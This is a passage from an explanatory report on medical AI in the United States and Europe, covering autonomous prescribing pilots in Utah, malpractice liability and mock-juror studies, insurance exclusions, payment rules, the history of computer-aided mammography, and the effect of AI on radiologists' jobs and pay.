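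Michelle Mello, who wrote the March critique, also expects "scope creep", in which a company expands an approved system with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Both companies want to expand. Doctronic's co-founder hopes to add injected diabetes medicines, and Nolla's medical adviser has mentioned acne patients from the age of 13, urinary infections and influenza. The contracts limit each AI to the services in its agreed plan. Under Doctronic's contract, the director of Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can approve a change in writing. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its contract with Nolla, requires all parties to sign. Neither requirement guarantees new clinical evidence. Eric Bressman, a University of Pennsylvania physician cited by TechTarget, proposes common standards for licensing AI, much as states license doctors.

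The strongest argument for the pilots is that many patients go without care. Utah's memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. Doctronic's co-founder attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, including cost as well as missing refills, so faster renewals could prevent only part of that harm. After three months, the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

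## How does liability limit what is handed to AI?

Utah's agreement not to enforce its conduct rules against Doctronic does not settle who would pay if a bad prescription renewal harmed a patient. In most American medicine, the clinician or the hospital would still pay, even when AI contributed to the error. This discourages hospitals from letting software work alone. It discourages doctors much less from using AI as an adviser, and may push them to follow the AI's advice.

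### Whom can a patient sue?

Suppose AI labels a head scan normal, a radiologist signs the report, and the patient turns out to have a brain bleed. The patient could sue three parties.

| Defendant | What the patient must show | What sign-off does to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Negligence: less care than a reasonably careful colleague would have taken | Strengthens it, because the clinician adopted the AI's answer as her own |
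| Hospital | An employee's negligence, or the hospital's own carelessness in choosing or monitoring the software | Keeps attention on the employee |
| Maker | A defect in the product that caused the injury | Weakens it in the US, because the maker can point to the clinician's decision |

According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), a negligence claim in either the United States or Germany requires that the clinician owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. American juries decide this after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely mainly on an independent, court-appointed medical expert.

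A claim against the software's maker is harder to win. One wrong answer doesn't prove the software is defective, since every diagnostic test makes some errors. The review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* adds that it is hard to establish what caused an error inside an opaque model. US courts have also not settled whether software counts as a product.

Many AI vendors protect themselves with contracts that require a physician to sign off and broadly disclaim liability (Medical Economics, 2026). In an Alabama wrongful-death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

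If nobody signs off on the software's decision, the patient has no careless reviewer to sue, and the hospital that let the software decide becomes the obvious defendant. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, on a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents.

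### When a radiologist overrules AI that was right

A clinician can face liability for ignoring good advice or for following bad advice. Researchers led by Michael Bernstein at Brown University tested the first case with more than 1,300 mock jurors (*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Brown University, 2025). In one scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers varied what the AI had found.

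*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged an abnormality the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Jurors were less likely to blame the radiologist when the AI had also missed it. Bernstein thinks that missing something AI found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without using AI.

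Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they also learned how often the AI was wrong. Without that information, jurors see only the flag that turned out to be correct, even when most of the AI's flags are false. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 head scans, of which 20 show a bleed. It flags 19 of those and, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, 49 of the other 980. Since 49 of its 68 flags are false, a radiologist who dismisses a flag is right about seven times in ten.

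Bernstein's group then tested whether the radiologist's routine affects how jurors judge her. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, in which 282 people acting as jurors read one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In one, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. She missed the bleed in both versions. Nearly 75% of the jurors thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

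Hospitals could lower their legal risk by having radiologists read each scan twice, but this would use up time that AI was supposed to save. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading protects the radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

These participants read a short scenario and did not sit through a trial. But most malpractice cases end in a settlement, which depends on what the lawyers expect a jury to do, so jurors' attitudes can affect payments even without a trial.

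### When a doctor follows AI that was wrong

Tacconelli and colleagues had participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in all four versions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

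| Dose given | AI's advice | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Americans rated the doctor 0.42 points higher for the same dose when the AI had recommended it, whether or not the dose was standard. German physicians, the group from which courts draw their experts, also judged a nonstandard dose more favourably when the AI had recommended it. In these ratings, the AI's agreement was a partial defence, even though its advice turned out badly. The American results replicate those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which used the same scenario with 2,000 US adults.

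The effects are small, and every group's average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants were fairly lenient with all the doctors. The German physicians were 248 volunteers from four academic hospitals, and all the answers date from 2023 and 2024.

Taken together, the experiments suggest that jurors judge a doctor more harshly for overruling AI that was right than for following AI that was wrong. A doctor who wants to avoid a lawsuit therefore has a reason to lean towards agreeing with the software, which could add to the over-reliance seen in some diagnostic trials. Agreeing with a false alarm usually means ordering another scan. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, says the follow-up causes patients anxiety and discomfort, and everyone pays for it.

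The public also seems to consistently view physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, according to Johns Hopkins research that Bettelheim cites.

### What will insurers cover?

Doctors and hospitals buy malpractice insurance, so an insurer can prevent autonomous use of AI even where a regulator allows it. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of US malpractice payouts, according to Mousa, and insurers fear that one broken algorithm could harm many patients at once. Standard contracts now often cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed and authenticated, and exclude diagnoses that software makes on its own. The insurer Berkley has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Under such a policy, a hospital that let software sign reports would have to pay for the software's errors itself.

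Some makers take on the risk instead. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye screener IDx-DR, carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse clinics for damages from the algorithm's misclassifications. This indemnity applies only if the clinic follows the FDA label exactly. A clinic that screened a patient already diagnosed with diabetic eye disease, for example, would lose the protection. An indemnity also protects a clinic only if the company has enough money to pay.

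Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its work in Utah. Anderson sees this as a possible sign that technology companies will accept some shared liability as their products become more autonomous.

### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, under which an injured person must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not that the maker was careless. It defines products to include software. Its preamble counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*.

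Several rules address the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside a model:

- If the patient presents a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can try to rebut this.
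- A maker that controls a product's updates remains liable for defects that an update introduces, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

The directive greatly reduces the protection that makers get from sign-off. If a defect and a radiologist's mistake together harm a patient, the mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient. A contract between the maker and the hospital can't limit the patient's claim either, so a licence like the one in the Alabama case wouldn't give the maker a defence against it.

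Sign-off can still affect whether a court finds the software defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the court has to consider the instructions for use. A court might expect less of software whose instructions tell a radiologist to check every scan than of software that reports on scans without a radiologist. It is also unclear whether a missed cancer counts as a defect when the maker has published how many cancers its software misses.

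Hospitals could also count as manufacturers, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A European hospital that built its own ambient scribe, as a hospital in Singapore did, might then face strict liability for its errors. Products on the market before 9 December stay under the 1985 directive, so the new rules will reach hospitals gradually. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered given the state of science at the time, although member states may remove this defence.

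The directive doesn't change the negligence rules for clinicians, which remain national. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for its return, while the centre-right opposed more regulation.

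### American proposals

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2025, would make developers immune from lawsuits over errors their AI makes while a licensed professional is using it for a client. In return, they would have to publish the system's test results, known limits and main instructions, and update these within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered fault. The immunity would not cover recklessness. Because the immunity depends on a professional using the tool, the bill would give companies a reason to keep a doctor involved.

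The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would make it easier to sue AI developers. It would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), people could sue in federal court over a defective design or a missing warning. A hospital that deployed the system could ask to be dropped from the case if the developer was available and solvent.

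State bills are also divided. California's *AB 2575* would stop defendants from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the AI frees them from liability. California's *AB 1979* (2026) would forbid clinical decisions based solely on software and require a licensed professional's independent judgement. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, would instead give AI providers a two-year provisional licence and a safe harbour from liability if they substantially comply. By mid-2026, no state had passed any of that year's bills on liability for harm from AI, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

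In November 2026, the AMA called for laws that shield physicians who use AI as intended and require AI companies to carry adequate insurance. If a hospital or insurer requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants it held responsible for the product's errors. One of the AMA's examples is an AI that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results that the physician can't check. The AMA's liability framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

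### What removing the reviewer could cost

A hospital deciding whether to let software report normal chest X-rays alone has to weigh the radiologist time saved against the cost of extra errors. As an illustration, suppose it has 100,000 such X-rays a year.

| Item | Assumption | Effect per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's time | Two minutes at $300 an hour | +$10.00 |
| Extra individual errors | One more serious miss per 10,000 X-rays, of which one in ten leads to a $500,000 payment | −$5.00 |
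| Software fault | 5% chance a year of a fault that harms 50 patients, half of whom receive $500,000 | −$6.25 |
| Net effect | | −$1.25 |

The fault in the third row is a bad update that goes unnoticed for three months, or 25,000 X-rays, and causes a serious miss in one of every 500. A larger share of these patients would receive payments because one investigation would identify them all. The total is $12.5 million, so a 5% chance of this fault each year costs $625,000 a year on average.

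Removing the radiologist would save $5 per X-ray if the software had no fault, but the fault costs more than that, so the hospital loses money. If monitoring caught the fault after one month instead of three, the fault would cost about $2.08 per X-ray, and the hospital would save $2.92. The case for autonomous AI can therefore depend as much on how quickly someone notices a fault as on the software's usual accuracy.

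The example may overstate the radiologist's value because it assumes that she would catch all of these errors. A radiologist who trusts the software would miss some of them. If she caught only half, the two error costs would fall by half, and removing her would save about $4.40 per X-ray.

Insurers are also wary because one software error can affect many hospitals at once, a risk that the average loss doesn't show. An insurer covering 100 such hospitals would make about 100 payments a year for individual errors. That number would rarely change much, so the insurer could set a sensible premium. But if all 100 hospitals used the same software, one bad update would cost $1.25 billion in a single year. An insurer might refuse that risk even at a premium that covered the average loss.

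An indemnity or a strict liability rule moves these costs to the maker, which would have to raise its price to cover them. This can still reduce the total cost, because the maker can test its updates and watch for faults across all its customers, while each hospital sees only its own faults. The AMA similarly argues that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand and prevent the risk. The price has to be high enough to cover claims, though. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, so one $500,000 payment would use up the revenue from 125,000 renewals.

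### Is liability the main barrier?

Physicians often say that liability limits their use of AI. The AMA's 2026 survey asked 1,419 of them to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks had the best average rank, at 3.0, and 31% of physicians put them first. Monitoring products after sale came next, at 3.4. A random ranking would average 4, so the preference for liability frameworks is real but modest. Physicians also listed coverage under standard malpractice insurance among the features they most wanted in an AI tool. Mousa's account of insurers' exclusions supports the same view for autonomous AI, since a hospital can't easily run a service that its insurer refuses to cover.

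Physicians' use of AI nearly doubled between 2023 and 2026 while liability questions remained unsettled. IDx-DR is an even better test of whether liability limits adoption, because its maker reimburses clinics for the algorithm's errors. Clinics still screen only a small share of eligible patients with it, so liability can't be the only thing holding it back. Liability probably matters most for software that would sign off on thousands of scans in place of a radiologist.

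The opposing view is that courts and insurers will follow the evidence. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law is not necessarily a barrier to AI. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include AI, in which case a doctor who didn't use it could be negligent. Jurors already seem to hold it against radiologists if they dismiss a finding that AI correctly flagged. If most hospitals in a country used AI to look for brain bleeds, a patient's lawyer could reasonably ask why one hospital did not.

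This argument is persuasive for assistive AI but much weaker for autonomous AI. The jurors in these experiments judged how a doctor had used AI advice, not a system that worked without a doctor. Even if the law required doctors to consult AI, a doctor would still be involved. Courts will also be slow to settle the matter, since malpractice cases can take years and few precedents exist. Insurers can rewrite their exclusions whenever a policy comes up for renewal, so a change in those exclusions would probably be the earliest indication that hospitals can let software sign off without a doctor.

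## How do workflow and payment affect which tools are used?

Even when liability is not a concern, a hospital may not use an AI tool, because clinicians have to spend time on its output and someone has to pay for it. But American payment rules have sometimes increased the use of a tool that did not help patients.

### One head scan with a detection tool added

The brain-bleed detection software in the previous section's malpractice example flagged 19 of the 20 bleeds in 1,000 head scans and raised 49 false alarms. Without it, the scanner sends the images to the hospital's archive, the scan joins a list, and a radiologist reads it, dictates a report and signs it.

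The software adds four steps. A routing program has to recognise the scan as a head scan and send a copy for analysis. The radiologist then opens the result, looks again at anything it flagged, and, if she disagrees, records why. She has a legal reason to record this, because a jury may later see the flag. Routing takes none of her time unless the result arrives after she has signed the report. Then she has to reopen the scan.

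The times in this table are invented.

| Extra step | Scans | Tool in a separate window | Tool built into the image viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the result | 1,000 | 10 seconds each, 167 minutes | 2 seconds each, 33 minutes |
| Check a false alarm | 49 | 2 minutes each, 98 minutes | 2 minutes each, 98 minutes |
| Record disagreement | 50 | 1 minute each, 50 minutes | 10 seconds each, 8 minutes |
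| Total | | About 315 minutes | About 140 minutes |

The 50 disagreements are 49 false alarms and one bleed that the software missed. With the separate tool, the radiologist spends an extra 19 seconds per scan. To recover that time, she would have to read each of the 932 unflagged scans about 20 seconds faster, which probably means looking at them less closely and perhaps overlooking the bleed that the software missed. The hospital still benefits because the software can move the flagged scans to the top of the list, so 19 patients with a bleed wait less.

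That benefit depends on where the hospital uses the tool. In an emergency department where 100 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, the same software would raise 95 correct flags and 45 false ones, so 32% of its flags would be false, compared with 72% here.

### When checking takes longer than doing

Suppose a task takes D minutes by hand, checking the AI's version takes C minutes, and the clinician has to redo a share q of the cases from scratch. The AI saves time only if

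C + q × D < D

A doctor might take three minutes to write a reply to a patient's message and one minute to check a reply drafted by AI. If she rewrites a fifth of the drafts, she spends an average of 1.6 minutes per message. She might take two minutes to read a chest X-ray and 1.8 minutes to check the AI's reading of it, since she can't confirm that an X-ray is normal without looking at all of it. If she rereads a tenth of the X-rays from scratch, she spends an average of two minutes on each, so the software saves no time.

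More accurate software reduces q but barely changes C. Even if the X-ray software never made a mistake, a radiologist who kept checking it would save only 12 seconds per X-ray. Saving a lot of reading time therefore requires software that reports some scans without her, as ChestLink does.

### Why tools inside the health record spread faster

A tool built into the electronic health record already has the patient's chart open and can put its output where the clinician works. The hospital has already signed a contract with the supplier and reviewed its security. A separate tool needs its own contract, review, connection and login. In the emergency department trial of SHAKED, doctors had to choose to open the tool, and use fell by more than half within four weeks.

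Convenience can also lead hospitals to use a poor tool. Epic's medical record software included a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers led by Karandeep Singh reported testing the model on 38,455 hospital stays. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

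Integration matters less for tools that don't need the patient's record, such as chatbots that summarise research.

### How American insurers pay for AI

Medicare, the US government's insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays for most outpatient care service by service. To bill separately for an AI analysis, a clinic needs a CPT code for it. A new service usually starts with a temporary code, called Category III, which lets clinics report the service but doesn't guarantee payment. After five years, the AMA reviews the code and replaces it with a permanent one, called Category I, if the service qualifies. In the meantime, the regional contractors that process Medicare's claims usually decide what to pay.

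*Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* found only two machine-learning services with permanent billing codes by late 2024. One is autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease, which IDx-DR performs. The other estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, which a cardiologist would otherwise measure by threading a wire into the artery.

Insurers pay far more for the heart analysis than for the eye test. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Medicare set a price of $930.34 for the heart analysis and $45.36 for the eye test in 2021. In California and New York, the insurer Anthem paid a median of $909.77 for the heart analysis and $127.81 for the eye test. If a camera, software and staff time for the eye test cost a clinic $20,000 a year (an invented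 figure), the clinic would need to test about 440 patients a year to break even at Medicare's price, or about 160 at Anthem's. A small practice may not have that many patients with diabetes who are due for a test, which could be one reason clinics rarely use IDx-DR despite its permanent code.

For hospital inpatients, Medicare instead pays a fixed amount for each stay, so new software adds to a hospital's costs unless it saves money elsewhere. Medicare makes temporary add-on payments for some new technologies. *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* gives the example of Viz LVO, a stroke-detection tool that could bring a hospital up to $1,040 per case. For the 2027 fiscal year, Medicare approved up to $137.53 per case for a tool that flags urgent findings on body CT scans, according to the American College of Radiology's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change*. Starting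 with the following year's applications, every technology will have to demonstrate a substantial clinical improvement to qualify.

Clinicians can't bill separately for most AI tools. A radiologist who reads a head scan with a bleed detector bills for an ordinary head scan, and the hospital pays for the software out of its own budget. Ambient scribes have still spread widely without a separate fee, so a tool doesn't need one to be adopted.

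Even when Medicare wants to pay for software, it has trouble setting a fee, because it bases prices on resources such as staff time and equipment, while software costs a lot to develop and very little for each additional use. In July 2026, Medicare proposed a temporary solution for hospital outpatients (Auble, 2026, *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*). The proposal would class 36 billing codes as medical software and move 21 of them into price bands for new technology, at roughly their 2026 rates, while officials work out a permanent method. Medicare issued the final rule in early November (Muoio, 2026, *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*), and its details may differ from the proposal.

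### What the claims show

Researchers have counted AI services in several sets of insurance claims, each with its own list of codes.

| Source | Whose claims | Period | AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 11 billion claims, mostly from private insurance | January 2018 to June 2023 | 91,510 |
| Morton, in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* | Radiologists' claims to traditional Medicare | 2018 to 2023 | 83,392 submitted, 39,535 paid |
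| Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* | 16 million privately insured adults | 2018 to 2023 | 14,133 |
| Manatt Health, on Mondaq | All of Medicare, including its private plans | 2023 alone | 157,956 |

Wu and colleagues, in *NEJM AI*, counted about one AI claim in every 120,000. Only two of the 16 kinds of AI service passed 10,000 claims, the heart analysis with 67,306 and the eye test with 15,097. Together they made up 90% of the AI claims. Clinics never billed for two others, an analysis of facial features and a measure of bone density from X-rays. The median age of the billing codes was about a year.

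Zhang and colleagues found that uses among privately insured adults rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, but only about one adult in 1,900 received any of these AI services over those six years. The heart analysis accounted for 75% of uses. Preferred provider plans, which let patients see specialists fairly freely, covered 44% of the patients who received AI, against 12% for health maintenance organisations, which control referrals more tightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tighter control may slow adoption. But they do not report how many people each kind of plan covers, so the difference could simply reflect which plans are more popular.

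Radiologists who bill Medicare for AI often receive nothing. Morton describes a study in which Medicare paid them $8 million and denied claims worth another $16.4 million, so it paid about a third by value. It paid 47.4% of the claims over the whole study period but only 31.8% in 2023, when radiologists submitted far more of them. The data did not include the reasons for denial. If a practice expects payment for one claim in three, it can count on an average of about a third of the listed fee per claim when deciding whether to buy the software.

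Claims for an AI tool can rise without clinics having adopted it. Manatt Health found that AI claims across Medicare rose from 4,135 in 2018 to 157,956 in 2023, with a jump in the third quarter of 2023. It suggests that the jump may have come from a Mayo Clinic study that ran an AI algorithm on heart traces. Almost 40,000 Medicare patients received an AI analysis of a heart trace under a code that took effect only in January 2023. Minnesota, where the Mayo Clinic is based, had nearly 13,000 recipients per million beneficiaries, while Vermont had 136.

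*AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Pajerowski, 2026) gives newer figures from Serif Health, a company that sells data on medical prices. In a national sample of claims, the number of patients receiving AI services rose from 6,300 in January 2024 to almost 17,000 in December 2025. By March 2026, insurers had agreed prices for these services with more than 200,000 medical organisations, yet only about 1,000 clinicians and organisations in the sample billed for them in a typical month of late 2025. The sample misses some billers, but the gap is far too large for that to be the main explanation. A code and an agreed price are evidently not enough to get most clinics to use a service.

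All these counts omit most AI in radiology. About 81% of the AI devices authorised in the United States are for radiology, according to Morton, but radiologists usually bill for them under codes that also cover scans read without AI. Claims are therefore good evidence only about the few services with their own codes.

### Computer-aided detection: adoption without benefit

In 1998, the FDA authorised the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammograms, and CAD became widely used in American radiology. The radiologist read the images, then looked again at any spots the software marked as suspicious. Nearly all the marks were false alarms, because only about five women in every 1,000 screened have cancer. Wu and colleagues note that early studies had indicated that CAD improved detection by up to 20%.

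In 2001 Medicare began to pay extra for mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD), and by 2010 radiologists were using CAD on about 74% of American mammograms.

Larger studies did not find this benefit. In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton compared results at 43 centres, seven of which had adopted CAD during the study. At those seven, the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. In 2015, a team led by Constance Lehman found no improvement in detection with digital images either. Across 625,625 digital mammograms, radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 both with and without CAD. By then CAD was costing over $400 million a year. Medicare stopped paying for it separately in 2018 and included the payment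 in the price of an ordinary mammogram.

The fee was probably not the only cause. The early studies were encouraging, and radiologists may have hoped that CAD would protect them from lawsuits over missed cancers. But a clinic paid for each use earns the fee whether or not the software finds anything, and Medicare kept paying for more than a decade after the first large study could have been done. A count of claims in 2010 would have made CAD look like the most successful AI in medicine.

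### Where a national programme pays

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) kept two readers rather than replacing one with CAD. In a trial of about 31,000 women that Fiona Gilbert and colleagues published in 2008, one reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it found 199. CAD did better there than in the American studies because it replaced a second reader instead of helping a single one. But the recall rate was somewhat higher with CAD (3.9% against 3.4%), and NHS clinics had no extra fee to earn by using it, because the NHS runs screening as a national programme with a budget.

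The same difference affects today's much better AI. A European programme that screens 100,000 women with two readers each needs 200,000 readings. If AI cut that by 44%, as in the Swedish trial, radiologists would do 88,000 fewer readings and, at a minute each, work nearly 1,500 fewer hours. The programme pays the radiologists, so it keeps the saving and can set it against the price of the software.

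American practices usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so AI cannot replace a second reading. To be useful, it has to find more cancers or speed up the only reader. Ambinder and colleagues compared screening at a US practice before and after it introduced Transpara, a commercial AI tool, and found no significant improvement, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*. A before-and-after comparison could miss a modest gain, but this one is closer to American practice than the European trials are. A tool can therefore be worth buying in Sweden but not in the United States, even if it is equally accurate in both.

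Workflow problems can delay the use of AI even when central funding is available. In 2023, the NHS in England set aside £21 million for hospitals to buy AI that helps read chest X-rays and CT scans. Researchers at University College London found that agreeing contracts took four to ten months longer than planned. By June 2025, 23 of the 66 hospital trusts were still not using the tools with patients. Staff were short of time, and the software had to work with many different and often ageing computer systems.

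## What has AI done to radiologists' jobs?

Most authorised AI devices are for radiology, and the best-known forecast that AI would make a profession obsolete was about radiologists. A decade later, the United States has more radiologists, and they earn more. But AI has saved most of them little time, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen if it saved them a lot.

### Hinton's two claims

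At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. *Is the Singularity Near?*, a transcription on a radiology teaching site, quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious that within 5 years" deep learning would do better than radiologists, because it would get a lot more experience. He added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

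The economist Joshua Gans was in the room and recalls that nobody on stage disagreed with Hinton. Writing almost ten years later, Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over reading images, from his prescription, that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the prescription also depended on things he knew much less about, such as what else radiologists do.

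The prediction was wrong after five years and is partly right after ten. On many single questions, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, software now matches or beats radiologists in tests. But Mousa points out that most products answer one question about one kind of image. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of American scans. Radiologists probably still beat AI at some tasks, although the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Willison quotes, knows of none that has been identified. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiology professor, has evaluated more than ten models that draft whole reports, and finds them weak at measuring abnormalities and locating them precisely (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*).

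In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. That assessment is fair for image analysis, though the timing matters a great deal to someone choosing a career.

Stopping radiology training in 2016 was bad advice for the decade that followed. The training often takes five or six years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*), so if American hospitals had admitted no trainees after 2016, the last ones would have finished in about 2021. Radiologists have lately left the profession at about 2.5% a year, and at that rate the country would have had about 12% fewer in 2026 than in 2021 (0.975⁵ ≈ 0.88). Caseloads rose by 25% between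 2018 and early 2025. A resident physician wrote in The New Republic that forecasts of AI replacing radiologists had led at least a few acquaintances to choose other careers.

The advice could still look better later. American radiologists practise for about 35 years on average, according to *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, so a doctor who began training in 2016 can expect to work into the 2050s. The evidence so far covers only the first few years of that career.

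### More radiologists, better paid

The most careful counts of radiologists are a few years old. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* describes a Yale study of national workforce data. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports how many radiologists are enrolled to treat Medicare patients, and the American College of Radiology (ACR) reports the share who leave the profession each year.

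| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | 34,328 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) | AuntMinnie |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) | AuntMinnie |
| Radiologists enrolled in Medicare | 30,723 (2014) | 36,024 (2023) | Imaging Technology News |
| Training places offered a year | 1,090 (2010) | 1,449 (2025) | AuntMinnie |
| Share leaving each year | 1.1% (2014) | 2.5% (2022) | ACR |

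The number of radiologists has grown slightly faster than the population but much more slowly than the number of training places, partly because more radiologists now leave.

Official employment statistics appear to contradict this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that 31,960 radiologists had jobs in May 2023, and Singulariki reprints a later official figure of 26,290, which would be a fall of 18%. But the bureau surveys employers, so it misses self-employed radiologists, and its 2023 estimate had a standard error of about 5%. The counts in the table end in 2022 or 2023, so they can't rule out a later fall, but the trends in pay and vacancies make one very unlikely.

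Radiologists' average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to the Medscape survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. A 2026 survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, found an average of $610,000. RT Medical, a radiology software company, reports that this was 6.6% more than in the previous edition, compared with a 2% rise for all specialties. Both surveys rely on what doctors choose to report. The official average for May 2023 was much lower, at $353,960, probably in part because it includes trainees. A tenth of the radiologists it covers earned less than $79,760. Mousa's figures show that pay rose 48% between 2015 and 2025. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that period, so the real increase was closer to a tenth.

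Employers are struggling to hire radiologists. RadBoard, a recruitment platform, counted 7,469 active job postings in May 2026, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. RadBoard has a commercial interest in a tight market, and its count may include the same job more than once if several recruiters advertised it. AuntMinnie's *ACR/RBMA workforce survey* reports that 67% of respondents already called their practices understaffed in the winter of 2022–23.

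Hospitals also want more trainees. They offered a record 1,478 places in diagnostic and interventional radiology in 2026, 5% more than in 2025, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). But the APDR, the association of directors of radiology training programmes, found that the number of applicants for diagnostic radiology had fallen by 15.5% since 2023, though it still expected about 1.6 for each place. Fear of AI may be one reason for the fall, but the association's figures don't establish that.

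Some press reports exaggerate the official job outlook for radiologists. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a reprinted CNN article, says that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, faster than the 3% for all occupations. The official projection for radiologists is 2.7%, below that average. The 5% figure is probably for the technologists who operate the scanners.

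### What faster reading does to the number of jobs

AI can save time only on the tasks it does. Mousa cites a 2012 study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals and found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching, and checking which scans colleagues had ordered. If AI cuts interpretation time by a third, each case takes 12% less time (0.36 × ⅓), and the same staff can handle about 14% more cases (1 ÷ 0.88).

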